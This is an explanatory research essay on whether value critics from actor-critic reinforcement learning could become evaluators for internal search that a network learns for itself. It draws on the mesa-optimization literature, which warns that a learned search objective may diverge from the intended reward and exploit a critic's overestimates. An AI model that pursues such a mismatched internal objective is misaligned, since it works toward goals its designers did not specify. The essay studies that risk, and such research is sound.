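# Whether critics trained to predict returns supply ready-made evaluators for later learned search

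## The proposal and the problem it is meant to solve

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the consequences of its own actions. At each step the program observes the state of its environment (the position on a chessboard, for example) and takes an action, and the environment sends back a number, the reward. The rule that maps states to actions is the *policy*. Training changes the policy so as to increase the *return*, the total reward from some moment onward:

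G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes distant rewards count for less.

The return from a state can vary because the environment or the policy may behave randomly. The *value* of a state s, written V(s), is the average return from s when a given policy chooses the actions. Q(s,a) is the same quantity with the first action fixed as a. A state's value can differ greatly from its reward. In a game that gives a reward of 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, a position in the middle of the game earns a reward of 0, but its value is 0.7 if the current policy wins from there seven times in ten.

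Actor-critic methods split the learner into an *actor*, which outputs actions, and a *critic*, which predicts value. The critic learns by regression. Training reduces the error in its predictions by gradient descent, which changes each of the network's weights slightly in the direction that helps. The critic affects the actor only through training. When an action turns out better than the critic predicted, training makes that action more likely in future. The link is more direct in off-policy methods, which can learn from the recorded experience of other policies. In these methods, as Zhou, Li and colleagues describe it, the critic provides the actor's loss (the quantity that training reduces). In both cases the critic outputs no actions, so removing it after training would not change how the actor plays.

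### Search, written by people or learned

A policy can map a state directly to an action, or it can search. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022), a forum post, defines search as a process that evaluates multiple candidates and returns the best one. A program that searches over actions needs a *world model* to predict which state each action would lead to, an *evaluator* to score the predicted states, and a selection step to compare the scores and pick an action. Deeper searches run the world model again on its own predictions, and the evaluator scores states several moves ahead.

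Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, asked when training would produce a network that does this by itself. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score high on an objective represented inside the system. The definition concerns mechanism rather than behavior, so a bottle cap, in their example, is not an optimizer, because it keeps water in the bottle without running a search. A trained network that meets the definition is a *mesa-optimizer*, or *learned optimizer*, and the objective it searches with is its mesa-objective. The mesa-objective comes from training rather than from the programmers, so it may differ from the reward they specified. Hubinger and colleagues regard learned optimizers as a safety problem largely because of that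 possible mismatch.

Plenty of systems search without being learned optimizers, because people wrote the search. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, is the standard example of *external search*. Its neural network scores positions and suggests moves, and a hand-written routine called Monte Carlo tree search uses those outputs to explore possible continuations, tens of thousands of positions for each move. The rules of the game, also supplied by the programmers, serve as a perfect world model. AlphaZero therefore shows that a learned evaluator can work well inside a search. It is no evidence that training can produce the search, since training did not produce this one. (Commenters on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* (2019), the forum version of one chapter by Hubinger and colleagues, did debate whether AlphaZero's network also performs some search of its own, but they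 were trading intuitions.)

A much smaller system provides an example of *internal search*, meaning search that a network learns in training to carry out within its own computation. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The agent is model-free in that its designers gave it no explicit world model or search routine. Its recurrent network repeats its computation three times before every move.

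Bush and colleagues would call the agent a planner only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted under their influence. They used linear probes, simple classifiers trained to read particular information from a network's internal activity, to decode the routes along which the agent would later push its boxes. By altering that activity, they could steer the agent onto other routes. Their evidence that the agent evaluated plans was more qualitative. In one level, for instance, the decoded plan begins with an appealing short route that cannot work and then changes to a longer one that can.

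In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then examined the weights of a network with the same architecture. They found weights that encode how each possible move changes a position, which amounts to part of a world model. The same weights extend plans forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. So training can produce something close to search, at least in a grid puzzle, though it is less obvious how training does this.

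### The assembly problem

Gradient descent is a local procedure. It changes a weight because the change improves performance now, not because the weight might be useful once some other part of the network exists. Local training can therefore reach a learned optimizer only if there is a path to one through the space of possible networks along which performance rises more or less steadily. Hubinger and colleagues call this issue *reachability*. They worry that such a path may not exist, because optimization algorithms are complex and a large portion of one might have to be in place before it improves performance.

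A small calculation makes the worry concrete. Suppose a network gives each action a the score

z(a) = h(a) + w·u(a)

and chooses actions with probability proportional to e^z(a). Here h(a) is a direct reaction to the current state, with no lookahead. The term u(a) is the evaluator's score for the state that the world model predicts after a. The weight w is the strength of the connection from this one-step search to the choice of action, and it starts at zero.

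By the chain rule, any gradient that reaches the evaluator or the world model through the agent's actions carries a factor of w. While w is zero they receive nothing, however useful they could become. What about w itself? Raising z(a) changes the expected return in proportion to π(a|s)·(Q(s,a) − V(s)), where π(a|s) is the probability of choosing a in state s. The push on w from state s is therefore proportional to

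Σₐ π(a|s) · (Q(s,a) − V(s)) · u(a)

which is the covariance, across the actions open to the agent in s, between how good those actions really are and how the evaluator scores their predicted results. If the evaluator's scores are noise, this averages out to roughly zero over many states. The same happens if the evaluator is excellent but the world model predicts the same state whatever the action. Each part waits for the others.

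This is a difficulty, but it is far from proof that learning search is impossible. Real networks start from small random weights, so no gradient is exactly zero, and an accidental correlation between u and Q may be enough to start learning. Every deep network has the same multiplicative structure, since early layers receive their gradients through later ones, and deep networks train well. The problem for search is that it competes with the direct term h(a), which receives a strong and useful gradient from the start of training and can account for most of the available improvement while the parts of a search are still too crude to contribute. Searching further ahead makes this problem worse because errors in the world model compound with every predicted step.

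A commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* argued that search generalizes well only if the system can accurately determine its options, the consequences of each, and the utility of those consequences. The commenter thought it extremely unclear whether a learned optimizer would do all three.

### The critic as a part built in advance

The proposal is that actor-critic training already builds one part of a learned search, the evaluator. The critic has its own loss for predicting the return, and better predictions lower that loss immediately, so its weights receive a gradient whether or not anything in the network searches. An accurate critic could therefore exist long before any planning does. Its output estimates how well things will go from a given state, which looks very much like what a search needs from its evaluator.

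In the calculation above, the proposal replaces a noisy u(a) with the critic's estimate of V for the predicted next state. In a deterministic game that gives reward only at the end, Q(s,a) equals the value of the state that a leads to, apart from discounting. So with a passable world model and a good critic, the covariance is positive in most states where the choice of action matters, and training pushes w steadily upward from the start. Gradient descent would no longer have to build an evaluator and a connection to it at the same time.

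The critic would bring a network closer to a learned optimizer, but the network would still need a world model. If that model is useless, the covariance vanishes again, and ordinary actor-critic training includes no separate loss for predicting the next state, though designers can add one. Even with a critic, training may not produce inner search, which uses computation and memory that the network could instead use to improve its direct reactions. Researchers dispute whether gradient descent favors inner search at all.

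Hubinger and colleagues list several factors that affect how readily training produces a learned optimizer, including the capacity of the model, the biases of the training process toward simple or fast solutions, and whether the network can store intermediate results. Critics are not on the list. They also discuss hard-coded optimization, where people write the search and the network supplies only the objective function. They expect this to reduce the benefit of a learned optimizer, since some of the searching is already done. In the critic proposal, the network also learns an objective function, but no search is attached to it, and the expected effect is to increase the benefit of a learned optimizer.

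If the proposal is right, it suggests that the resulting system would pursue the critic's prediction of return as its mesa-objective. That objective would be closer to the programmers' reward than an arbitrary one, but it would include all of the critic's mistakes, and a search for high-scoring states will tend to find states that the critic overrates.

### Four conditions

A ready-made evaluator has to satisfy four conditions, and different evidence bears on each of them.

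*Existence* means that a value circuit forms before planning does. A critic that predicts well at the end of training is weak evidence of this, because its accuracy may come from planning that developed earlier in the same network. Bush and colleagues found that their agent's plans emerged at the same stage of training as its ability to benefit from extra computation, so researchers can estimate when planning emerged by examining saved copies of a network. Measuring the critic's accuracy in those same copies would show which came first.

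The critic must also *rank* states correctly, especially *sibling states*, which are reached by taking different actions from the same state. A critic can have a low prediction error and still rank siblings badly, because the error is averaged over all the states in the training data. For example, two Sokoban boards that differ by one push look nearly identical, yet one may be solvable and the other not, and a critic can score them about the same with little effect on its average error. Researchers can test ranking directly by playing on from each sibling and comparing the results with the critic's scores. They can also attach a hand-written search to the critic and see whether the agent plays better.

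Another condition is *access*, which means that the computation that chooses actions must be able to reach the value circuit. If the actor and critic are separate networks, the actor's computation never passes through the critic's weights, so the condition fails. Many systems instead have a *shared trunk*, a set of layers that both parts use, with a small output head for each. The Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues analyzed derives its next action and its value prediction from the same final hidden state. Even a shared trunk may not be enough. If the value is computed only in the last layers, it is not available to a search that has to run earlier. A circuit that responds only to the state the agent currently observes also cannot score an *imagined state*, one that the network represents as a possible outcome. Researchers can partly determine access from the network's architecture,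 and they could learn more by probing for value at earlier points in the computation.

*Recruitment* is the condition that training connects the search to the existing value circuit rather than building a new evaluator next to it. A new evaluator could be quite simple, such as one that disfavors planned paths that run into walls, without predicting return. The most direct test is to change the value circuit's output in a network that already plans, leave the rest alone, and see whether the network's plans change. Bush and colleagues intervened on the plans themselves, which showed that the plans influence behavior but did not show what scores them. It would also help to train the same architecture without a critic. If it learns to plan just as quickly, the critic contributed little.

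The proposal needs all four conditions to hold in the same system. Learned search could not use a critic in a separate network it cannot access, however accurate that critic was. If the critic were accessible but ranked siblings in the wrong order, using it would make the agent's choices worse, so training would not strengthen the connection. Evidence for one condition also may not support the others. AlphaZero's strength may be evidence about ranking, but it is not evidence about recruitment, because programmers connected its evaluator to its search by hand.

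## How actor-critic training builds a value estimate without any planning

The existence condition requires a value circuit to form before planning does. Actor-critic training makes this plausible because the procedure that trains the critic uses only states the agent has already visited. It never predicts a future state or compares two possible actions.

### One training step

When the agent is in state s, the actor assigns a probability to each available action, and the program samples an action a from those probabilities. The environment returns a reward r and the next state s′. The critic then estimates the values of both states, V(s) and V(s′).

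To train the critic by regression, the program needs a target y, the number that V(s) ought to have matched. It can wait until the episode ends and use the full return G. Or it can use the reward it has just received plus the critic's own discounted estimate for the next state, y = r + γV(s′). Researchers call this *bootstrapping*. It gives the critic something to learn from immediately, but the target inherits any error in V(s′). The gap between the bootstrapped target and the current estimate is the *temporal-difference error*:

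δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The critic's loss is the squared error (y − V(s))², with y treated as a constant. With a bootstrapped target, gradient descent changes the critic's weights φ as follows:

φ ← φ + α·δ·∇V(s)

Here α is the step size (absorbing a factor of 2) and ∇V(s) is the direction to move the weights to raise V(s). The simplest critic is a table with one entry per state, and its update is V(s) ← V(s) + αδ.

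If V(s) = 0.5, r = 0, V(s′) = 0.7 and γ = 0.99, the target is 0.99 × 0.7 = 0.693, so δ = 0.693 − 0.5 = 0.193. With a step size of 0.1, the table entry for s moves from 0.5 to 0.5193.

The same 0.193 is also an estimate of the advantage, meaning how much better a turned out than the critic expected. It scales the update to the actor's weights θ, with a step size β:

θ ← θ + β·δ·∇log π(a|s)

The gradient term points in the direction that makes action a more probable. Suppose the actor stores one score for each of two actions, picks an action with probability proportional to e^score, and currently gives each a probability of 0.5. With β = 0.1, the score of a rises by 0.1 × 0.193 × 0.5 = 0.00965 and the other score falls by the same amount. This raises the probability of a from 0.5 to about 0.505.

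If the program had used the full return and the agent had later lost, G would be 0 and the error would be −0.5. The critic's estimate would fall to 0.45 and action a would become less probable, even though it led to a better state. Errors like this average out over many episodes, but they make learning noisy.

The environment supplied s′, so the critic needed no world model to produce it. Bootstrapping still lets information about distant outcomes reach early states. After a first win, the value of the last state before the win rises. The next time the agent passes through that state, the value of the preceding state rises too. Eventually a state ten moves from victory can have a high value, although the system has never searched ten moves ahead. The estimate summarizes what happened to the agent on earlier visits.

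### Between one step and the full return

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, introduced the standard compromise between the two kinds of target. They first add up the temporal-difference errors of k consecutive steps, each discounted. The intermediate values cancel, which leaves k real rewards, one estimate at the end, and the baseline:

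r_t + γr_{t+1} + … + γ^(k−1)r_{t+k−1} + γ^k V(s_{t+k}) − V(s_t)

Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) averages these sums over all k, with weights that shrink by a factor λ for each extra step. The average simplifies to

Â_t = δ_t + (γλ)δ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

Setting λ = 0 gives the one-step error δ_t, and λ = 1 gives the full return minus V(s_t). In the example above, suppose the next step has an error of −0.1, later errors are zero, and λ = 0.95. The advantage is then 0.193 − 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.1, or about 0.099, so the negative error cancels roughly half the credit that action a would have received. In experiments on simulated robots, Schulman and colleagues usually got the best results with λ between 0.9 and 0.99.

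The order of the updates also matters. Schulman and colleagues update the actor before the critic, because a critic that had already overfitted the new data could drive every δ to zero, and the actor would learn nothing. *T1* (2026), which trains a language model to work in a computer terminal, updates the critic first but gives the actor the values computed before that update.

### What the critic's loss measures

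The loss contains the critic's estimate and the target, and no term for how well the agent plays. For any guess v about a state s, the expected squared error against the full return splits into two parts:

E[(v − G)² | s] = (v − V(s))² + Var(G | s)

The critic cannot affect the second part of the error, which comes from randomness in the game and in the policy. The first part is smallest when v equals V(s). Regression on returns therefore pushes the critic toward the expected return *under the current policy*, which may be far below what good play could achieve from s. If the policy always blunders in a winning position, an accurate critic gives that position a low value. As the actor improves, the expected returns change and the critic has to learn the new values.

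Nothing in this loss depends on whether the actor ever uses V, which is how the critic escapes the assembly problem.

The loss also does not depend on how the network computes its estimate. A table cannot plan, but its entries approach the true values if the policy is fixed and each state is visited often enough, so an accurate value estimate does not require planning. A deep network might still compute V(s) partly by simulating what comes next, if that reduced its error.

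### Why the baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged

When the critic serves only as a baseline, the actor can tolerate large errors in it. Let b(s) be any number that depends on the state and not on the action. The policy gradient, with the baseline subtracted, is the average over visited states and chosen actions of

∇log π(a|s) · (Q(s,a) − b(s))

In a given state, the baseline contributes

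Σₐ π(a|s) · ∇log π(a|s) · b(s) = b(s) · Σₐ ∇π(a|s) = b(s) · ∇Σₐ π(a|s) = b(s) · ∇1 = 0

The first equality holds because π∇log π = ∇π, and the last holds because probabilities always sum to 1. The baseline therefore adds nothing to the average, however inaccurate it is.

The choice of baseline changes the variance of the actor's updates but not their average. Suppose an actor picks between two equally likely actions, one that always returns 1 and one that always returns 0. With no baseline, the update to the better action's score is 0.5 when the actor picks that action and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.25. With the correct baseline of 0.5, the update is exactly 0.25 in both cases. With a baseline of 10, it is −4.5 or +5, which still averages 0.25 but would be too noisy to be useful in a small batch.

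In *EVPO*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) added random noise to the outputs of a converged critic for FrozenLake, a game in which the player must cross a slippery grid without falling into holes. The actor did worse as the noise grew, and its training collapsed completely when the noise had a standard deviation of 10, about twenty times a typical state value.

The proof covers GAE only when λ = 1. For smaller λ, the advantage also includes V(s′), which doesn't count as a baseline in the proof because s′ depends on the action. Errors in V(s′) can then push the actor in the wrong direction on average. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) also includes this bias in its theory. Bootstrapping therefore uses the critic to estimate the value of the state an action led to. A one-step search would need the same kind of estimate before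 acting, for states the agent has not reached.

A successful actor is weak evidence of an accurate critic. Some successful training methods have no critic. GRPO, which is popular for language models, samples several responses to the same prompt and uses their average return as the baseline, so a model trained only this way has no critic for a later search to use.

### Critics that score actions

So far the critic has estimated V(s), but other algorithms train a critic to estimate Q(s,a), which takes the action as an additional input. One is deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), designed for continuous actions such as the torques in a robot's joints. Its actor outputs a single action μ(s), and its critic learns by regression toward r + γQ(s′, μ(s′)). Marchesini and Amato (2023) explain in *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search* that training then adjusts the actor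 to maximize the average of Q(s, μ(s)). The gradient passes through the critic to the action and then into the actor's weights. If the critic's output would rise with slightly more torque, training makes the actor apply slightly more torque. Soft actor-critic (SAC) works similarly but keeps the policy random and adds a bonus for randomness.

An action-value critic comes closer to a ready-made evaluator, since it can compare several actions from one state without a world model. A state-value critic can do that only if something else predicts the state that each action leads to. However, the baseline proof does not cover an actor trained through Q. That actor moves toward whatever actions the critic scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. TD3, a successor of DDPG, therefore trains two critics and uses the lower estimate in its targets. Schulman and colleagues preferred state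 values, partly because a function of the state alone has fewer inputs and is easier to learn.

### How accurate critics are in practice

Regression pushes the critic's estimates toward the true values, but it might do so slowly or badly. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas et al., 2018) compared critics with their training targets and with the true value function. The critics matched their GAE targets well, but on states held out from training, their estimates differed from the true values by about 50%.

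These results are compatible because a critic can match its targets while both are wrong. A GAE target is the critic's own earlier estimate plus the estimated advantage, so it depends partly on the critic's predictions unless λ = 1. The error against the true values was small on states in the training data, which suggests that the critics generalized poorly. This kind of error is more worrying for search because many imagined states will be ones the agent has never visited. However, a critic with an average error of 50% could still be useful. For example, a critic that always output exactly half the true value would have that error but still rank every state correctly.

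Ilyas and colleagues also measured the variance of the gradient with the learned critic as the baseline, with the true value function, and with no baseline. The learned critic reduced the variance, but by much less than the true values would have. Marchesini and Amato attribute such failures to critics that get stuck in local optima, where no small change to the weights reduces the error. They periodically copy the critic, perturb each copy's weights, and keep whichever has the lowest error. Agents trained this way earned higher returns on simulated robot tasks, so at least some of the inaccuracy came from the optimizer and was avoidable.

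Recent work on language models tracks accuracy over the course of training, usually with a measure called *explained variance*:

EV = 1 − Var(G − V(s)) / Var(G)

An EV of 1 means the critic predicts every return exactly, and 0 means it does no better than a constant. Pan and colleagues show that EV equals (B − A)/(B + R), where B is the variance of the true values across states, A is the variance of the critic's errors, and R is the randomness left in the returns once the state is known. A negative EV therefore means the critic's errors vary more than the true values do. A low positive EV is harder to interpret, because even a perfect critic cannot score above B/(B + R).

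Pan and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter language model to play Sokoban using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common actor-critic algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. For roughly the first 150 training steps, the critic predicted returns less accurately than a constant would have. It improved later, and training went faster when they first trained the critic for 200 steps with the actor fixed. On FrozenLake, the critic lost some of its improvement around step 80, when the actor stopped improving.

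*Knowing When to Ask* (2026), on language models that learn to use tools, reports a steadier rise in EV on held-out data. The critic of a seven-billion-parameter model passed 0.60 after about 100 steps and finished at 0.79, while that of a three-billion-parameter model passed 0.60 after about 150 steps and finished at 0.76. These step counts exclude the critics' warm-up phase.

So critics of this kind can become fairly accurate within a few hundred updates. That is encouraging for the existence condition, but the curves do not establish that the value estimate came before planning. Language models start reinforcement learning with considerable ability from pretraining, possibly including some planning, and neither study measured planning alongside the critic's accuracy.

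A critic can also reach a high explained variance (EV) by using information that a search would not have. *Le Critique* (2026) gives the critic privileged information during training and finds that it explains more of the variance in every environment tested, which makes it a better baseline. But a search could not rely on the critic's estimates if they depend on information that is missing at deployment.

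### Accurate on average, flat within an episode

An average can also hide important changes in value within a single response. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, trained a four-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and checked its critic at intermediate points in 64 of its responses. At each point they had the model finish the solution between 128 and 256 times, and the fraction of correct answers gave a good estimate of the true value. The true value often changed sharply from one point to the next, for example when the model made a decisive mistake, but the critic's estimate barely moved and sometimes moved in the wrong direction.

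More training did not fix this. The critic got better at distinguishing responses that would succeed from those that would fail, but its estimates varied less within each response. A measure that pools many responses could therefore improve while the critic became less sensitive to individual steps, which suggests it may be poor at ranking sibling states.

Li and colleagues trace part of the flattening to the loss. In their setup γ = λ = 1 and the only reward R comes at the end, so every position in a response has the same target. For T positions with estimates v₁ to v_T and average v̄, the loss is

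(1/T) Σ (v_t − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ (v_t − v̄)²

The last term is the variance of the estimates within the response, so training directly penalizes any change in estimated value along the way. The earlier result, that squared error is smallest at the true value, applies to an average over many visits to the same state. But a long mathematical solution may pass through states that no other response reaches, and the estimates that best fit a single response all equal R. The critic can recover the true values only by generalizing across similar states, which becomes harder as the number of states grows. Li and colleagues tested this on FrozenLake, where the true values are known. When they enlarged the grid without changing the training settings, the critic's estimates became smoother and less accurate.

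The flattening depends on how the critic is trained. When Li and colleagues applied the critic's loss at only three or four widely spaced points in each response, the critic's error fell by 36% when measured 30% of the way through, by 11% at 60% and by 21% at 90%. The model's average score on mathematics tests rose from 37.6% to 45.6%.

### Looking for value inside the network

Accuracy describes the critic's output, whereas Dumas, Laurito and colleagues looked for value in the internal activity of PPO agents that played Pong against each other. They reported this work in a status update on the forum LessWrong, and mostly studied an agent whose actor and critic were separate networks.

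Their main method used no labels. In Pong, one player's gain is the other's loss, so if f(s) is the value of a position to one player and f(s*) is its value from the opponent's point of view, the two should add up to zero. They trained a linear probe to reduce

(f(s) + f(s*))² + c·[(1 − |f(s)|)² + (1 − |f(s*)|)²]

where the constant c sets the weight of the second term, which prevents the probe from simply outputting zero everywhere. In the late layers of the critic, the probe found a direction that behaved like value. In the early layers and in the actor it tended to find other features that also flip between the two players' views, namely which side the ball was on and which side it was approaching.

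They also trained probes with the critic's output as the label, and these could recover value from the actor's activity as well as the critic's. The critic result is close to a check that the method works, since a network trained to output value should contain it near the output. The actor result is weak evidence that the actor computes value, because a labeled probe might combine features such as the ball's position into an estimate that the actor never computes.

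Dumas and colleagues acknowledge that they did not quantify how well their probes matched either the actual returns or the critic's estimates. The critic was a poor reference because it rated most positions as about even until the ball had passed the agent. They also trained agents whose actor and critic shared layers, which would make a value circuit easier for the actor to access, but did not inspect those agents.

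## What search demands of an evaluator that a training baseline can lack

A critic makes a good baseline if its return estimates are roughly accurate in the states the policy visits. A search uses the critic to compare sibling states, which are reached by taking different actions from the same state, and picks the one with the highest estimate. This works only if the critic ranks sibling states correctly, and the agent may never have visited most of them.

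*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* gives an extreme example of the difference. The method trains a small probe to predict a language model's expected reward from its hidden states, and uses the prediction as the baseline. To keep the gradient unbiased, it takes the baseline for each response from a separate response to the same prompt. The baseline therefore contains no information about the individual steps of the response it applies to, so a search could not use it to choose between two steps. The method still matched DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, on mathematics problems while using less compute.

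### A critic that explains 95% of the variance

Suppose the true values of states have a variance of 0.2 and the critic's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, which is a variance of 0.01. The critic then explains 1 − 0.01/0.2 = 95% of the variance in the true values. (Its explained variance against actual returns would be lower.)

Now suppose a search has to choose between two siblings whose true values differ by Δ = 0.02. If the critic's errors are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the errors on the two siblings have correlation ρ, the critic orders them correctly with probability

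Φ( Δ / (σ√(2(1 − ρ))) )

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With independent errors this is Φ(0.14), or about 56%, which is barely better than tossing a coin. With a correlation of 0.98 it is Φ(1), or about 84%.

Correlation between siblings' errors helps because any error they share cancels out when they are compared. A critic that overrates every continuation of a chess position by 0.1 still puts them in the right order. The average size of the errors is the same with or without correlation, so a critic that is right 56% of the time can have the same explained variance as one that is right 84% of the time.

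The formula assumes that the critic's errors are unrelated to the true gap. That fails if the critic cannot detect what makes the siblings different. For example, a critic could give both siblings the average of their true values and be otherwise perfect. Each estimate would be off by 0.01, so the critic would explain 1 − 0.0001/0.2 = 99.95% of the variance, but it could not rank any pair of siblings. The flattening that Li and colleagues measured within responses pushes real critics in this direction.

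Choosing the worse of two siblings 0.02 apart in value loses only 0.02. With independent errors, the same critic would correctly order siblings 0.2 apart about 92% of the time, so it might help a search avoid blunders even if it is little use for choosing between two decent moves. But small losses add up over an episode with many choices. On pairs 0.02 apart, choosing by the critic's estimates loses about 0.009 per choice on average, compared with 0.01 for choosing at random.

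### Values for a policy that search would change

An accurate critic gives a low value to positions that the current policy plays badly, even if the agent could play them well with search. Suppose the policy finds the only winning sequence in a chess ending one time in ten, so the critic gives the position a value of 0.1. An agent that could search might win from there nearly every time, but the low value would steer its search away from the position.

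Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, found that the value of a partial solution depends heavily on which model will finish it. They asked GPT-5 to estimate the chance that a much weaker language model would correctly finish a partial solution to a mathematics problem. Its mean squared error was 0.164, which fell to 0.129 when the prompt included the weaker model's size and average success rate. An eight-billion-parameter critic trained to predict that model's actual results reached 0.051. GPT-5 was better at mathematics but lacked information about the weaker model.

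There is a good theoretical reply to this objection: a search can improve on a policy without knowing the values under better play. Suppose V is exactly right for the current policy, and the agent now picks the action with the highest r + γV(s′). The average over the old policy's actions cannot exceed the best action, so in a deterministic environment

V(s) ≤ r₁ + γV(s′)

where r₁ and s′ result from the searching agent's choice. The same inequality holds at s′, so V(s) ≤ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²V(s″), and so on. Continuing forever turns the right-hand side into the searching agent's full return. One-step search on an exact V is therefore never worse than the policy the critic learned from, and it is better whenever the agent reaches a state where some action beats that policy's average.

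In the chess ending, the agent may at first miss a win it could have found. But as search changes the agent's play, the critic trains on the new results and its estimates rise. Alternating between improving the play and updating the estimates in this way is known as *policy iteration*. If a search developed inside the actor, ordinary training would do something similar, because the critic predicts the returns of the whole agent, including any search it performs.

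Approximate values weaken the guarantee considerably. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) restates a standard result that if the critic's worst error against each successive policy stays below e, the eventual loss relative to optimal play is at most 2γe/(1−γ)². For γ = 0.99 and e = 0.01 this bound is 198, which guarantees nothing in a game where returns lie between 0 and 1.

### Unfamiliar states and the highest score

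If the policy takes an action once in ten thousand tries, the resulting state has almost no influence on the critic's training. A search is meant to consider actions the policy would not otherwise have taken, so it needs scores where training has corrected the critic least. People who build an external search can allow for this, as AlphaGo's designers did when they chose the positions for training its value network. In an internal search, the imagined states would also come from a learned world model and may not resemble the representations the critic received in training.

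Shan and colleagues tested critics on unfamiliar problems. An ordinary critic's mean squared error was 0.067 on problems like its training problems and 0.131 on MATH-500, another set of mathematics problems. The error was only 0.052 on the AIME 2024 competition problems and 0.058 on the GPQA science questions, which the researchers considered even less familiar. These figures are hard to compare because the error also depends on how much the true values vary. If a model almost always fails, a critic can get a low error by predicting failure everywhere. The test also used new questions, whereas search requires a critic to evaluate unusual moves within a familiar task.

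A critic's errors do more harm when search picks the option with the highest score, because that score is likely to be an overestimate. Suppose several options have the same true value and the critic's errors on them are independent and Gaussian with mean zero. On average, the highest score will exceed the true value by about 1.5 standard deviations with 10 options and about 2.5 with 100. A baseline doesn't have this problem, because training uses its estimate for whatever state the agent was in and doesn't select states for their high estimates.

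If the options are equal in value, picking an overrated one does no immediate harm. The danger is greater when the critic scores some options more accurately than others. Suppose a familiar move is worth 0.7 and the critic scores it perfectly, while 100 unfamiliar moves are each worth 0.5 and the critic scores them with independent errors of standard deviation 0.1. About 90% of the time, at least one unfamiliar move scores above 0.7, and the search picks a move worth 0.2 less than the familiar one.

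Shared errors reduce this effect too. With a correlation of 0.98, the part of the error that differs between options has a standard deviation of only 0.014, so the highest-scoring of 100 equally good options would score about 0.035 above their average. Continued training also helps, because an agent that acts on an overrated move sees the result, and the critic can learn from it. Underrated moves don't get the same correction if the agent never tries them.

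### What lookahead can guarantee

The loss from using a slightly inaccurate evaluator is bounded. Let V⋆(s) be the value of s under optimal play, and suppose the evaluator's score V̂(s) is within e of V⋆(s) in every state. Singh and Yee (1994) showed in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* that an agent choosing the action with the highest r + γV̂(s′) loses at most 2γe/(1−γ) compared with optimal play.

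The proof is short, and *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) gives a more general version. Take the state s in which the agent's loss is largest, and call that loss L. In a deterministic environment, let the optimal action earn r_o and lead to s_o, and let the agent's choice earn r_a and lead to s_a. The agent chose its action because it scored at least as high:

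r_o + γV̂(s_o) ≤ r_a + γV̂(s_a)

Each score is within e of the optimal value, so

r_o + γV⋆(s_o) ≤ r_a + γV⋆(s_a) + 2γe

The left-hand side equals V⋆(s). The agent's actual return from s is r_a plus γ times its return from s_a, and that return is at most L below V⋆(s_a). Subtracting gives L ≤ γL + 2γe, so L ≤ 2γe/(1−γ).

To extend this to a search of depth h, define a *backup* as the operation that replaces each state's score with the highest r + γV̂(s′) available from it. A backup leaves V⋆ unchanged, and the discount factor shrinks any difference in the scores of later states. One backup therefore reduces the evaluator's worst error from e to γe. As *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains, a search of depth h acts like a one-step search whose evaluator has already gone through h − 1 backups. The worst error is then γ^(h−1)·e, and substituting this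 into Singh and Yee's bound gives

loss ≤ 2·γ^h·e/(1−γ)

Looking further ahead lowers the guaranteed limit on the loss an inaccurate evaluator can cause. With an evaluator error of e = 0.1 and a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the bound falls from 1.8 for one step to about 0.70 for ten. With γ = 0.99, it falls only from 19.8 to 18.1. If returns lie between 0 and 1, the search would then have to look 299 steps ahead before the bound fell below 1, the largest possible loss. With γ = 1, a common choice for language models, there is no bound. Actual losses may be far smaller, since the bound assumes the worst possible arrangement of errors.

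Critic training also doesn't directly reduce e, the largest error in any state, measured against optimal play. A critic that predicts a weak policy's returns perfectly can have a large e. The derivation also assumes a perfect world model. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) gives a bound with separate terms for errors in the evaluator, the world model and the search. Searching further ahead shrinks the evaluator's term but compounds the world model's errors.

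### Game trees on which deeper search does worse

Decisions can get worse with deeper search even when the guarantee improves. *Pathology on Game Trees* (Nau, 1980) identified an infinite class of game trees on which searching deeper makes the choice of move increasingly random. The programs Nau had in mind use *minimax*, which scores the deepest positions it reaches and works backward, assuming that each player will pick their best move. His result is consistent with the bound because actual losses can grow with depth while staying below a loose upper limit.

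A simple game shows how search can amplify an evaluator's errors. Each position offers two moves, and the wins and losses at the bottom of the tree are independent of one another. Suppose 61.8% of the bottom positions are wins for the player about to move, a proportion that then holds at every level above. The evaluator labels positions as wins or losses and mislabels a random 1% of them. A position is lost if both moves lead to a win for the opponent, so an error about either one is enough to make it look winnable. Won positions are somewhat less likely to be misjudged. The overall error rate at first grows by about 24% per level, and after ten levels minimax misjudges about 7.5% of positions. If the evaluator is equally accurate at every depth, the player would do better to apply it directly to the next positions than to search deeply.

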